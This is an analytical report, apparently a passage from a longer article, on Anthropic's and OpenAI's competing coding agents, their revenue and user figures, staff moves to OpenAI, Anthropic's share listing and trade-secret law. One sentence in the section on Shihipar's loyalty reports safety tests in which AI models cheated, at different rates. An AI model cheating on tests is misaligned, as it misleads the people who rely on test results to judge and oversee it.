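Anthropic's filing also helps explain why comparisons by revenue and by user numbers can give opposite results. The company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies publish before they first sell shares, on October 26. In the third quarter, people on Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, spent less than $75 a month on average if they did not use Claude Code, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times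 as much.

The heaviest users of Claude Code spent up to about $1,500 a month each, which is 20 times the $75 upper limit on the other users' average. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also reports the $75 limit from the filing, but the multiple of 20 comes only from 华尔街见闻.

At those rates, Anthropic earns as much from five heavy users of Claude Code as a competitor would earn by winning a hundred of their colleagues who don't use it.

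Most programmers spend far less than $1,500 a month. *Manage costs effectively*, Anthropic's guide for customers, puts the average cost of Claude Code in large organisations at $150 to $250 per developer a month. The cost stays below $30 per day of use for 90 percent of users. If the average is in that range and the top 5 percent spend $1,500, they account for 30 to 50 percent of total spending. This calculation is rough, since the guide and the filing may cover different customers and dates, but it suggests that a few very active users account for much of Claude Code's revenue.

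Wu managed products at both ends of this range. Rijo quoted Anthropic's claim that Cowork's adoption had "outpaced" Claude Code's at the same point after launch. But most of Cowork's intended users are in the group that spends less than $75, so Cowork could spread faster than Claude Code and still add less revenue.

OpenAI had an even wider gap between use and payment. Willison noted in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. Anthropic may earn 75 times as much from one heavy Claude Code user as OpenAI does from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. Willison argued that coding and office agents had finally given both companies products that businesses would pay $200 or more per person a month to use.

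### Why 5 million and 35 million are different counts

Codex had about 600,000 weekly users in January 2026, and over the first three months of the year it had less than a quarter as many users as Claude Code, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). Its Windows version was poor, and many developers thought Claude was better with large projects.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*). About a fifth were knowledge workers who weren't developers, which leaves roughly 4 million developers. The number of non-developers was growing more than three times as fast.

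On September 29, OpenAI reported more than 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The June figure covered only Codex, so the new total doesn't show that Codex grew sevenfold in under four months. OpenAI began counting the two products together after it released ChatGPT Work in July.

A combined total of 35 million users doesn't show how many people use Codex. Codex could have stayed at 5 million users while ChatGPT Work attracted 30 million, or reached 25 million while ChatGPT Work attracted 10 million. Only the second split would mean that OpenAI had won over a huge number of programmers. It is also unclear how OpenAI counts someone who uses both products.

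OpenAI also had not explained whether "active" in the July figures meant daily or weekly, or what a person had to do to count, as 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out. Some of those counted may have been ChatGPT users who tried the new agent once. OpenAI was encouraging heavy use at the time by repeatedly resetting customers' limits and suspending a cap on their usage over five hours.

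Figures that people attribute to Codex alone may include ChatGPT Work. In August Sottiaux said that Codex had passed 20 million active users, but internal data that CNBC obtained put OpenAI's coding and work agents together at about 20 million, so both figures probably count the same people.

There is no comparable figure for Claude Code. Anthropic said in February that the product's weekly users had doubled since the start of the year, but did not give the number. According to 华尔街见闻, the filing contains no daily or monthly user counts and no number of paying subscribers. Codex may well have overtaken Claude Code among programmers during the summer, but the public figures are not enough to show this.

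OpenAI's growth seemed to worry Anthropic. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users in July, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent. 董 described this as a response to OpenAI. The timing supports that, although Anthropic might have planned the offer earlier.

### What businesses were buying

Companies' spending is a better guide to the business market than weekly users, but the available measures count different things. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, a financial software company. The data covers only purchases by Ramp's own customers, and the comparison predates Codex's summer growth.

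OpenAI said in September that 2.5 million businesses used its products. Anthropic said in its filing that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. These figures don't show which company had more business customers, because a two-person shop with a ChatGPT subscription could count towards OpenAI's total, while even a fairly large Anthropic customer could miss the $100,000 threshold.

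The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published the broadest survey in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) on November 3, the day of Wu's farewell post. Between September 8 and 26, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 people who make decisions about AI at US businesses, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. Menlo combined their answers with its own market analysis.

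It estimated that Anthropic received 55 percent of what businesses spent on language models through developer interfaces, up from 40 percent the year before. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 13 to 24 percentage points.

*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) used the same report to argue that one company had pulled far ahead in coding. But the coding figures it quoted give only a combined total for Claude Code and Codex of $24 billion a year out of $34 billion, up from about $1 billion in 2025. The 55 percent covers every use of the models, including customer service and document search, so it is not Claude Code's share of the coding market.

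If Claude Code was still earning about $15 billion a year, as TickerTrends estimated in August, that leaves roughly $9 billion for Codex. This calculation combines two estimates made a month apart by different methods, and Menlo counts only business spending, so either number could be off by billions. Still, $9 billion is well over a quarter of Claude Code's revenue. If both TickerTrends growth rates refer to revenue, Codex was probably adding more dollars each month than Claude Code by August, though it was still smaller.

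If both products had kept growing at their August rates, Codex's revenue would have caught up with Claude Code's around the start of 2027. Growth rates measured over four weeks seldom last that long, and a successful new Claude model could have changed them. But the calculation makes it likely that Claude Code was still earning more when Wu left.

According to Menlo, revenue at Cursor and other independent coding companies nearly tripled to $10.1 billion, but their share of the market fell from almost four fifths to about 30 percent. Wu had left Anthropic for Cursor in 2025, when the independents still had most of the market. By 2026 the main contest was between Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that trained their own models. The independents, Claude Code and Codex together account for the whole $34 billion, so Menlo seems to have left out GitHub Copilot or counted it elsewhere.

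Menlo discloses in the report that it has invested in Anthropic, and a message at the top of the web page now congratulates "the team at Anthropic" on going public. That is a good reason to be careful with the exact percentages, although Anthropic also has the higher revenue of the two companies.

OpenAI was also becoming more of a supplier to businesses. 虎嗅网, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers grew by about 50 percent between the start of July and late August, compared with 35 percent for the whole company. Brockman said in November that business customers brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

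If half of OpenAI's July run-rate came from businesses, its business revenue was a little over $20 billion a year. Usage charges, mostly from businesses, made up about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. At Anthropic's July pace, that share would be about $52 billion a year. Both companies had grown by November, but OpenAI would have needed to more than double its business revenue in three months to reach Anthropic's July level.

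### Which company had the better model

A coding agent's performance depends mostly on its model, and the lead in models changed more than once during 2026. 虎嗅网 reported in June that GPT-5.3 Codex had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a general measure of intelligence in February and beaten it by more than 10 percent on one of the main coding tests. A few months later, PitchBook reported that Anthropic was ahead again. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent.

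Both companies had replaced those models before Wu moved, so the scores are weak evidence of how their models compared in November. Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic had a difficult summer is more recent, but it is one close observer's impression, not a test result. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent, but that figure compares the model only with its predecessor.

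These tests also measure models more than products. Programmers choose an agent partly for how it asks permission, how quickly it works and how much it costs, and Wu worked on these aspects of the product. Rojas argued that companies are slow to switch once they have built their tests and review process around one agent. If so, Anthropic could keep customers for months after OpenAI released a better model, and OpenAI would need more than a good benchmark score to win them over.

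### The figures side by side

A dash in the table means that there is no matching figure.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Coding agent's run-rate | Over $2.5 billion | – | Claude Code only, from Anthropic |
| April | Business customers in Ramp's data | Ahead for the first time | Behind | Ramp's own customers |
| Second quarter | SWE-bench Pro score | 69.2% | 58.6% | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since replaced |
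| April to June | Revenue | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | All products |
| June | Weekly users | – | Over 5 million | Codex only |
| End of July | Company run-rate | About $65 billion | Over $40 billion | All products |
| July 13 to August 10 | Growth of coding agent | 5.2% | 20.8% | TickerTrends' estimates |
| July to September | Revenue | $17.0 billion | – | All products |
| September | Business spending on models | 55% | 31% | Menlo's estimate for developer interfaces |
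| September | Business customers | Over 11,900 | 2.5 million | Anthropic: those worth $100,000 or more a year; OpenAI: all businesses using its products |
| September 29 | Weekly users | – | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work together |

Menlo and TickerTrends appear to conflict mostly because they measured different periods. Menlo compared September 2026 with a year earlier, so its comparison included Claude Code's enormous growth in the spring. TickerTrends looked at four weeks in the summer, after that growth had slowed. Anthropic could easily have widened its lead over the year while losing some of it in July and August.

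### Catching up or adding to a lead

If OpenAI was catching up, hiring Wu was a way to learn from the company ahead of it. Revenue is the best evidence that OpenAI was behind. Anthropic had earned far more in the second quarter, had the larger share of business spending in September and probably still had the bigger coding agent. OpenAI's executives had also talked as if the company was behind in the spring, when Simo called Anthropic's gains a wake-up call.

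OpenAI may have been adding to a lead when it hired Wu. On this reading, its agents were already doing well, and it took a senior product manager from a competitor that was slowing down. The growth rates support this, as does the 35 million figure if the comparison includes everyone who uses an agent, not just programmers. Anthropic's weaker third quarter is also consistent with it. OpenAI had achieved its growth without Wu, so it did not need her to rescue Codex.

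Claude Code probably still led in the business market, where most of the money is, although a few months of faster growth by Codex had narrowed the gap. OpenAI had the advantage in reach, but most of that came from ChatGPT's existing audience.

According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic had told investors in a filing that Claude often enters a company because one employee, typically a programmer, starts using it and persuades colleagues to follow. Anthropic warned that a competitor with a larger consumer business could win over those employees first and gain revenue as a result. OpenAI had such a business, and Wu's new job covered both its consumer product and its coding agent.

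If 1 percent of those products' 35 million weekly users began spending $1,500 a month, as Anthropic's heaviest users may do, OpenAI would take in another $6.3 billion a year.

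## Other departures from the Claude Code team and Anthropic's stock market listing

Wu was one of several people who worked on Claude Code and left Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who designed tools for agents, and Austin Lau, who marketed the product, also joined OpenAI. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, may have joined too. Morris, Shihipar and Wu all left in the last nine days of October, less than a month before Anthropic's shares started trading, and the timing led people to ask whether money was a factor.

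### Who left and where they went

The dates below are American ones.

| Person | Work at Anthropic | Left | Next job | Evidence for the next job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthony Morris | Desktop version of Claude Code | October 23 | Possibly OpenAI | A leaker's post, which Morris had not confirmed by November 27 |
| Thariq Shihipar | Agent tools | Probably October 23 | OpenAI | His own announcement on November 25 |
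| Cat Wu | Head of product | October 30 | OpenAI | Her own announcement, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Austin Lau | Growth marketing | Not public | OpenAI | His own announcement on November 4, according to 爱范儿 |

钛媒体 dated Morris's departure to October 23 and Shihipar's to October 24, while 爱范儿 dated both to October 24. October 24 began in Beijing when it was 9 a.m. on Friday, October 23, in San Francisco, so both men probably left that Friday.

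Shihipar joined Anthropic after a friend urged him to try Claude Code, around the time Claude 4 came out in May 2025. He worked on the kit that outside developers use to build agents, and on the tool that lets Claude ask the user a question. When he left, he said he would rest before starting anything new. 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported his move at 11:25 a.m. Beijing time on November 26, the evening of November 25 in San Francisco.

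Morris's move is much less certain. On November 18, Beijing time, a leaker who posts as Arfur Grok wrote that Morris had joined OpenAI. 爱范儿 counted Morris among four people OpenAI had taken from Claude Code, but acknowledged that he had not announced the move himself. OpenAI had reorganised its desktop apps in July, so his experience would be useful there, which makes the rumour plausible but does not confirm it.

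Lau was Anthropic's first growth marketing employee and worked to get developers around the world to use Claude Code. According to 爱范儿, he announced on the same day as Wu that he was joining Codex's growth team.

Jenny Wen, who worked on Cowork's design, reportedly went to xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Sunil Shah reportedly left too, though the destination isn't clear. The evidence for both departures is thin, and neither person is among the three departures 信報 counted in early November or the four people on 爱范儿's list.

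The published totals differ partly because 信報 counted people leaving Anthropic before its listing, while 爱范儿 counted people joining OpenAI, including Morris. 爱范儿 exaggerated in concluding that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team, since Cherny was still at Anthropic and only two of the four people on the list were engineers.

The three people who left in October all spoke warmly of Anthropic. Morris called leaving the hardest decision of his career, and joked that he finally had time to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Shihipar wrote that he deeply shared the company's mission. He also recommended following some members of the Claude Code team, including Cherny and Wu, who announced her own departure about ten days later.

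These posts make a public falling-out unlikely, but they are weak evidence that everyone was happy. The three were saying goodbye to friends, and people who own shares in a company that is about to go public have an extra reason not to criticise it.

### How employee shares work

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning the employees earn them gradually. In a common arrangement, an employee receives no shares during the first year, a quarter of them at the end of that year, and the rest monthly over the next three years.

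If someone with a grant of 48,000 shares left after 26 months, they would keep 26,000 and give up 22,000. At Anthropic's eventual offer price of $83, the lost shares would be worth about $1.8 million, and each extra month at the company would have been worth $83,000. Wu had also been at Anthropic for about 26 months, but her grant is not public, and the company may have given her new terms when she returned from Cursor in 2025.

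Private companies often grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, on the condition that the employee works for long enough and the company goes public or is sold. If someone leaves after meeting the first condition but before the second is met, the contract determines whether they keep their units. Many contracts let them keep the units they have already worked for. If a contract cancelled those units, leaving three weeks before a listing would cost the employee a lot of money.

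Shares in a private company are also hard to sell because they have no public market, so some companies arrange occasional sales to outside investors. Anthropic did this in February 2026 for certain current and former employees, at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic allows employees to sell shares at $350 billion valuation*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Investors had between $5 billion and $6 billion ready for the purchase. Some of Wu's colleagues could therefore sell shares months before the listing, though at a much lower price. It is not publicly known whether Wu sold any.

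Employees usually can't sell their shares as soon as their company lists. US law restricts the resale of shares that a company issued privately, unless the company registers them or an exemption applies, according to the law firm Cooley's model prospectus text. The banks that run the offering also ask insiders to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, because heavy selling on the first day might push the price down. Lock-ups typically last 90 to 180 days, sometimes with earlier releases in stages, according to the investment platform Allocations (2026).

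### The listing

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the document on October 26, the first working day after Morris and Shihipar probably left. It added its third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2, and in another on November 10 it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

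Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both numbers. It offered 980 million shares at $83, and trading began on November 19. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the first trade was at $111.50, at 11:50 a.m. in New York. The shares ended the day 17 percent above the offer price, but on November 24, their fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91. Fortune reported that by December 4 they had recovered to roughly $120, about 45 percent above the offer price.

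爱范儿 attributed part of the early fall to a decision by Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the sale. The banks had an option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the offer price. Banks usually sell these extra shares to investors at the start, and if the price then falls, they can buy shares back on the market, which supports the price. Morgan Stanley used the whole option early, so the banks no longer needed to buy shares back.

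### When staff could sell

Anthropic's lock-up was unusually permissive on the first day. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the November 10 amendment allowed directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to 316 million shares, or 10 percent of their locked-up holdings, as soon as trading began. The number was 315 million in the final prospectus.

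Other restricted shares would follow in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists releases of up to 303 million shares each on December 15 and January 5, then 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion become available shortly after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Some of these shares belong to outside investors, so the totals don't show how many shares employees can sell on each date.

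For many employees, 10 percent was a lot of money. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. People who joined early probably own far more than recent hires.

Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that the filing let both current and former employees sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. So Wu could leave Anthropic before November 19 and still take part, as long as she had vested shares and met the filing's other conditions.

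A former employee with 100,000 vested shares could have sold 10,000 on the first morning for about $1.1 million before tax, if they got the opening price. The remaining 90,000 were worth about $10 million at that price, $7.4 million at the close on November 24 and $10.8 million on December 4. The employee would have kept those shares after leaving, so even if they joined OpenAI, they would still have a large financial interest in Anthropic doing well. Wu may be in this position, but her holdings are not public.

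### Did they wait for their shares?

People who left on the eve of the listing could still sell the shares that had already vested. They lost only their unvested shares, and they would have lost some shares by leaving at any point before all of them vested. 钛媒体 asked whether these people did not want the money, which assumes that leaving meant giving it up.

The more common suspicion is that those who left stayed until their shares were secure. Wu denied at least part of this. 凤凰网科技 reported that she explicitly ruled out the timing of share sales as a factor in her decision. Her statement is believable, because leaving on October 30 did not let her sell any sooner or, as far as the filing shows, make her wait any longer.

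But the denial doesn't rule out a better offer from OpenAI, or that two years of Anthropic shares had made her rich enough to choose a job for other reasons. The lock-up terms could also have encouraged departures even if nobody planned a sale around them. More people might have stayed a little longer if former employees had been unable to sell for a year.

It is unclear when staff learned the terms. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company planned to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Employees may have known the final rules before the public did, but someone deciding in September whether to resign might still not have known them.

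The vesting dates would help most in settling whether Morris, Shihipar and Wu timed their exits for the money. The suspicion would look much stronger if each had received a large block of shares in mid-October, but it would be hard to believe of anyone who had given up a block due in November. It would also help to know whether their contracts required them to be employed on a particular date to keep their restricted stock units.

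Resignation numbers for the whole company would also help explain the departures. Nearly everyone at Anthropic owned shares and faced the same listing date, so the shares would be a good explanation if departures rose in every department in late October. A rise only on the Claude Code team would more likely have a cause particular to that team, such as offers from OpenAI. The timing of those offers would matter too, since an approach in September would explain an October resignation even without the listing.

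None of this is public, and it probably won't come out through share trading records. US rules require directors, top executives and very large shareholders to report their trades, and Wu, Morris and Shihipar were probably in none of those groups. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but as MarketWatch noted, that total does not show how many of the sellers were insiders.

Selling shares is weak evidence that someone wants to leave. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Novaknown. They included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were still running the company.

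The shares probably made it easier to leave, since someone with millions of dollars in vested stock can afford to take a risk or a long holiday. But there is no good evidence that the shares determined when Wu or the others left.

### The argument over Shihipar's loyalty

After Shihipar announced his move, someone told him online that a person who truly believed in safe AI would not have changed companies, and that he had really moved for a big pay packet, 爱范儿 reported. OpenAI has not disclosed his pay.

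The criticism had some merit because Anthropic presents safety as its reason for existing. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Its registration statement gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shihipar had publicly endorsed the mission only a month earlier.

Shihipar defended his move by replying that he believed in a race to the top and that nobody would benefit if one company dominated. The "race to the top" is one of Anthropic's own main arguments, and its leaders have used the phrase for years. They argue that a laboratory with high safety standards puts pressure on its competitors to match them, because customers, employees and governments start to expect the same from everyone.

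The products he worked on offer some support for this. OpenAI added automated review to Codex a month after Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code, although the two companies may have developed it independently. But automated review also makes agents easier to sell, so this example doesn't show what happens when a safety measure slows a product down or drives customers away.

Even if the race to the top works, it does not explain why Shihipar should move to OpenAI, since Anthropic could put pressure on OpenAI while still employing him. His move would help only if he improved OpenAI's standards or if losing him pushed Anthropic to improve its own. According to 云头条's summary of his announcement, he thought he could contribute most at OpenAI and wanted to improve AI products for more than a billion people. He also said that both companies had an important part to play and that he would keep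 supporting his former colleagues.

His separate point about dominance depends on which company looks more likely to dominate. Anthropic had higher revenue, so joining OpenAI could help keep the two in balance. But OpenAI had a far larger audience, so another experienced engineer could equally help it pull further ahead.

The critic's argument assumes that Anthropic is clearly the safer place to work, which is hard to establish from outside. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although one set of tests can't show which company is more responsible overall. Dina reported that protesters outside Anthropic's Nasdaq debut were calling for a freeze on AI, so they would presumably see little virtue in staying loyal to either company.

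People can also believe in a mission and want more money, so even a very large salary would not prove that Shihipar had been insincere. His choice of work at OpenAI will be better evidence of his priorities. The tool that lets Claude ask questions helps keep users in control, and he could do similar work on Codex.

### Who took over from Wu

The November reports of Wu's departure did not name a successor. Anthropic may have chosen someone internally without announcing it, or divided her work among several people.

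Cherny stayed, according to 钛媒体, so Claude Code kept the person with the most influence over its long-term plans. Someone else would have to take over Wu's part of the partnership.

Anthropic may find her departure harder to cope with in Cowork and its other products for people who don't program. It had also lost Morris, who in mid-October was still answering users' complaints about the desktop version of Claude Code and promising improvements. If the report about Wen is right, the company lost one of Cowork's designers too.

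## Hires in both directions and what a new employee may bring

Several well-known former OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic before Wu left it for OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined in August 2024, the same month as Wu. He said he wanted to focus on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He also praised OpenAI's support for alignment research and called his decision personal.

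Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that Schulman had left Anthropic too, after only five months, to join a company run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His reasons were unclear. Five months gives a researcher little time to produce work that outsiders can see.

Other prominent hires have also left quickly. According to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), Meta hired the AI researcher Ruoming Pang in July 2025 with a pay package reportedly worth more than $200 million, and Pang left for OpenAI the following February. Wu stayed at Cursor for two weeks.

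### Karpathy, Chan and Steinberger

Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. He had left OpenAI about two years earlier to start an education company, though Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, described him as defecting. He said he was eager to get back to research. His job was to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

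Karpathy had already tried something similar on his own. In March he let a coding agent experiment unsupervised on a small model's training code for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which he said cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. He described the method publicly, so Anthropic could have copied it without hiring him, but as an employee he could apply it to training code that outsiders never see.

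Clive Chan announced in June 2026 that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic. He was the second person to join OpenAI's custom chip programme and worked there for about 2.4 years, according to Pulse 2.0 (2026). He said Anthropic's talent, values and ambition had impressed him, and that he wanted to "climb a new mountain from the bottom again". Observers wondered whether Anthropic was planning more hardware of its own. Chan said he could not yet discuss many details of OpenAI's chips, which the company planned to start using in the second half of the year.

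Anthropic was also adding experienced people to Claude Code itself. Addy Osmani joined the team from Google in 2026.

Peter Steinberger's move to OpenAI in February 2026 most resembles Wu's, because OpenAI hired him largely for his ideas about what an agent should do. He had built OpenClaw, an agent that controls apps on a person's own computer, as a side project. Sam Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". Steinberger wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and said this would require access to the latest models and research, as well as more thought about safety.

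In *Sam “Claws” Attention Back OpenAI*, Malik thought Steinberger would help Codex because he was one of its heaviest outside users. A heavy user knows where a product falls short of its advertising and can do more to fix that as an employee. Wu had joined the Claude Code team in much the same way, after sending Cherny long lists of bugs. One unconvinced reader of Malik's wrote that great development takes a team.

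It is hard to tell who was right. Codex gained users quickly in the months after Steinberger arrived, but OpenAI also released better models in that time. OpenAI's dots, released in September, sound like the personal agents Altman had in mind, though that doesn't show how much of the work was Steinberger's.

### Which company was gaining staff

These cases involve famous people, so they are a poor guide to where most employees go. The best-known figures come from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, according to Fortune (2025). The report also found that Anthropic kept more of its staff. But according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, that comparison covered people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so all of them joined before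 Claude Code existed.

SignalFire's next report (2026), published in June, did not update either figure. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer numbers, which the data company Zeki compiled in August. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The first row below comes from SignalFire and the others from Zeki.

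| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| People hired for each one who left, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |
| Annual growth in research and engineering staff | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |
| Where people who left DeepMind in the past year went | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |

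A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave. But Anthropic's faster growth does not explain the whole gap. Anthropic made 22 hires for each departure, a net gain of 21 people. If it grew by 152 percent in 2025, it lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 per 100. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone.

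Zeki's figures support SignalFire's finding that Anthropic was better at keeping people, at least until the end of 2025. They do not show whether the eight-to-one flow between the two companies had changed, because Nolan gives no count of direct moves between them.

Zeki's figures also don't cover the autumn departures from the Claude Code team. Its data collection ended two months too early, and it leaves out managers and non-technical staff, so Wu and the marketer Austin Lau probably would not have been counted. A few departures would barely change Anthropic's ratio, but the ratio counts everyone equally, and Anthropic could hire 22 good engineers without replacing Wu's experience of managing Claude Code since its launch.

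### What California law allows

Wu could announce a job with a competitor five days after leaving because California gives employers very little power to stop such moves. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Even if Wu had signed such an agreement, Anthropic probably could not have enforced it in California.

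Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased plans, source code and customer data can qualify. An employee who leaves can't lawfully take such information to a new employer, and the new employer can be liable if it knowingly acquires or uses the information.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI can legally hire hundreds of Apple employees in California. But he said OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had brought confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

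Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over a series of hires, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at about the same time, but she did not accept that as evidence of misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

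xAI's second attempt concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about the training of its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case again on June 15, this time without allowing another version. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning: employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and the question alone does not suggest that they want anything confidential. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

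xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July. Appeals there often take a year or more, so Lin's ruling may not be the last word.

OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) had also argued that xAI was relying on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor can't help using the old employer's secrets. They said California does not recognise the theory. If it did, Anthropic might have been able to challenge Wu's appointment without any evidence that she had taken or revealed anything, because she would find it hard to plan Codex without remembering the plans for Claude Code.

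### When documents move too

Judges have been more willing to intervene when a company can identify specific information. In April 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, in a dispute between two companies that supply labelled data to AI developers. One had interviewed and then hired the other's employee. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the order barred the hiring company from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information it had allegedly obtained through the interview and hiring.

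Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is also about particular files and objects. Apple accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of emailing himself information before leaving Apple, and an engineer, Chang Liu, of keeping an Apple laptop and downloading dozens of confidential files after leaving. Fortune (2026) reported another allegation, that OpenAI encouraged candidates to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell sessions".

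OpenAI denies wanting or having Apple's secrets. But in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to have 14 employees' devices copied for investigators.

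OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. According to Shultz's *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026), OpenAI alleges that an Apple employee joined it briefly and returned to Apple with dozens of confidential documents. OpenAI also argues that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal accounts, which makes it easy to accuse them of theft when they leave. Apple denies the counterclaims, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). At the end of November the case was ongoing and both sides' main accusations were unproven.

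By OpenAI's count, 400 people had moved from Apple, fifty times as many as in the xAI case. That number probably would not have helped Apple's case much without its claims about emails, laptops and prototypes.

A company can win a trade-secret case even if a new employee brought know-how with them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if xAI's case against OpenAI had continued, xAI would still have had to prove that OpenAI used the alleged secrets. An engineer might remember an unusual training setting and try it at a new company, and the finished model may contain no obvious trace of where the idea came from.

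A product manager's influence is hard to trace for a different reason. Anyone can see a competitor's released features and copy many of them, so a Codex feature that resembles one in Claude Code would be weak evidence of Wu's influence.

### What Wu can use at OpenAI

There is no public sign that Wu took anything confidential. She still has to decide what she can say at work, which may be awkward in ordinary meetings.

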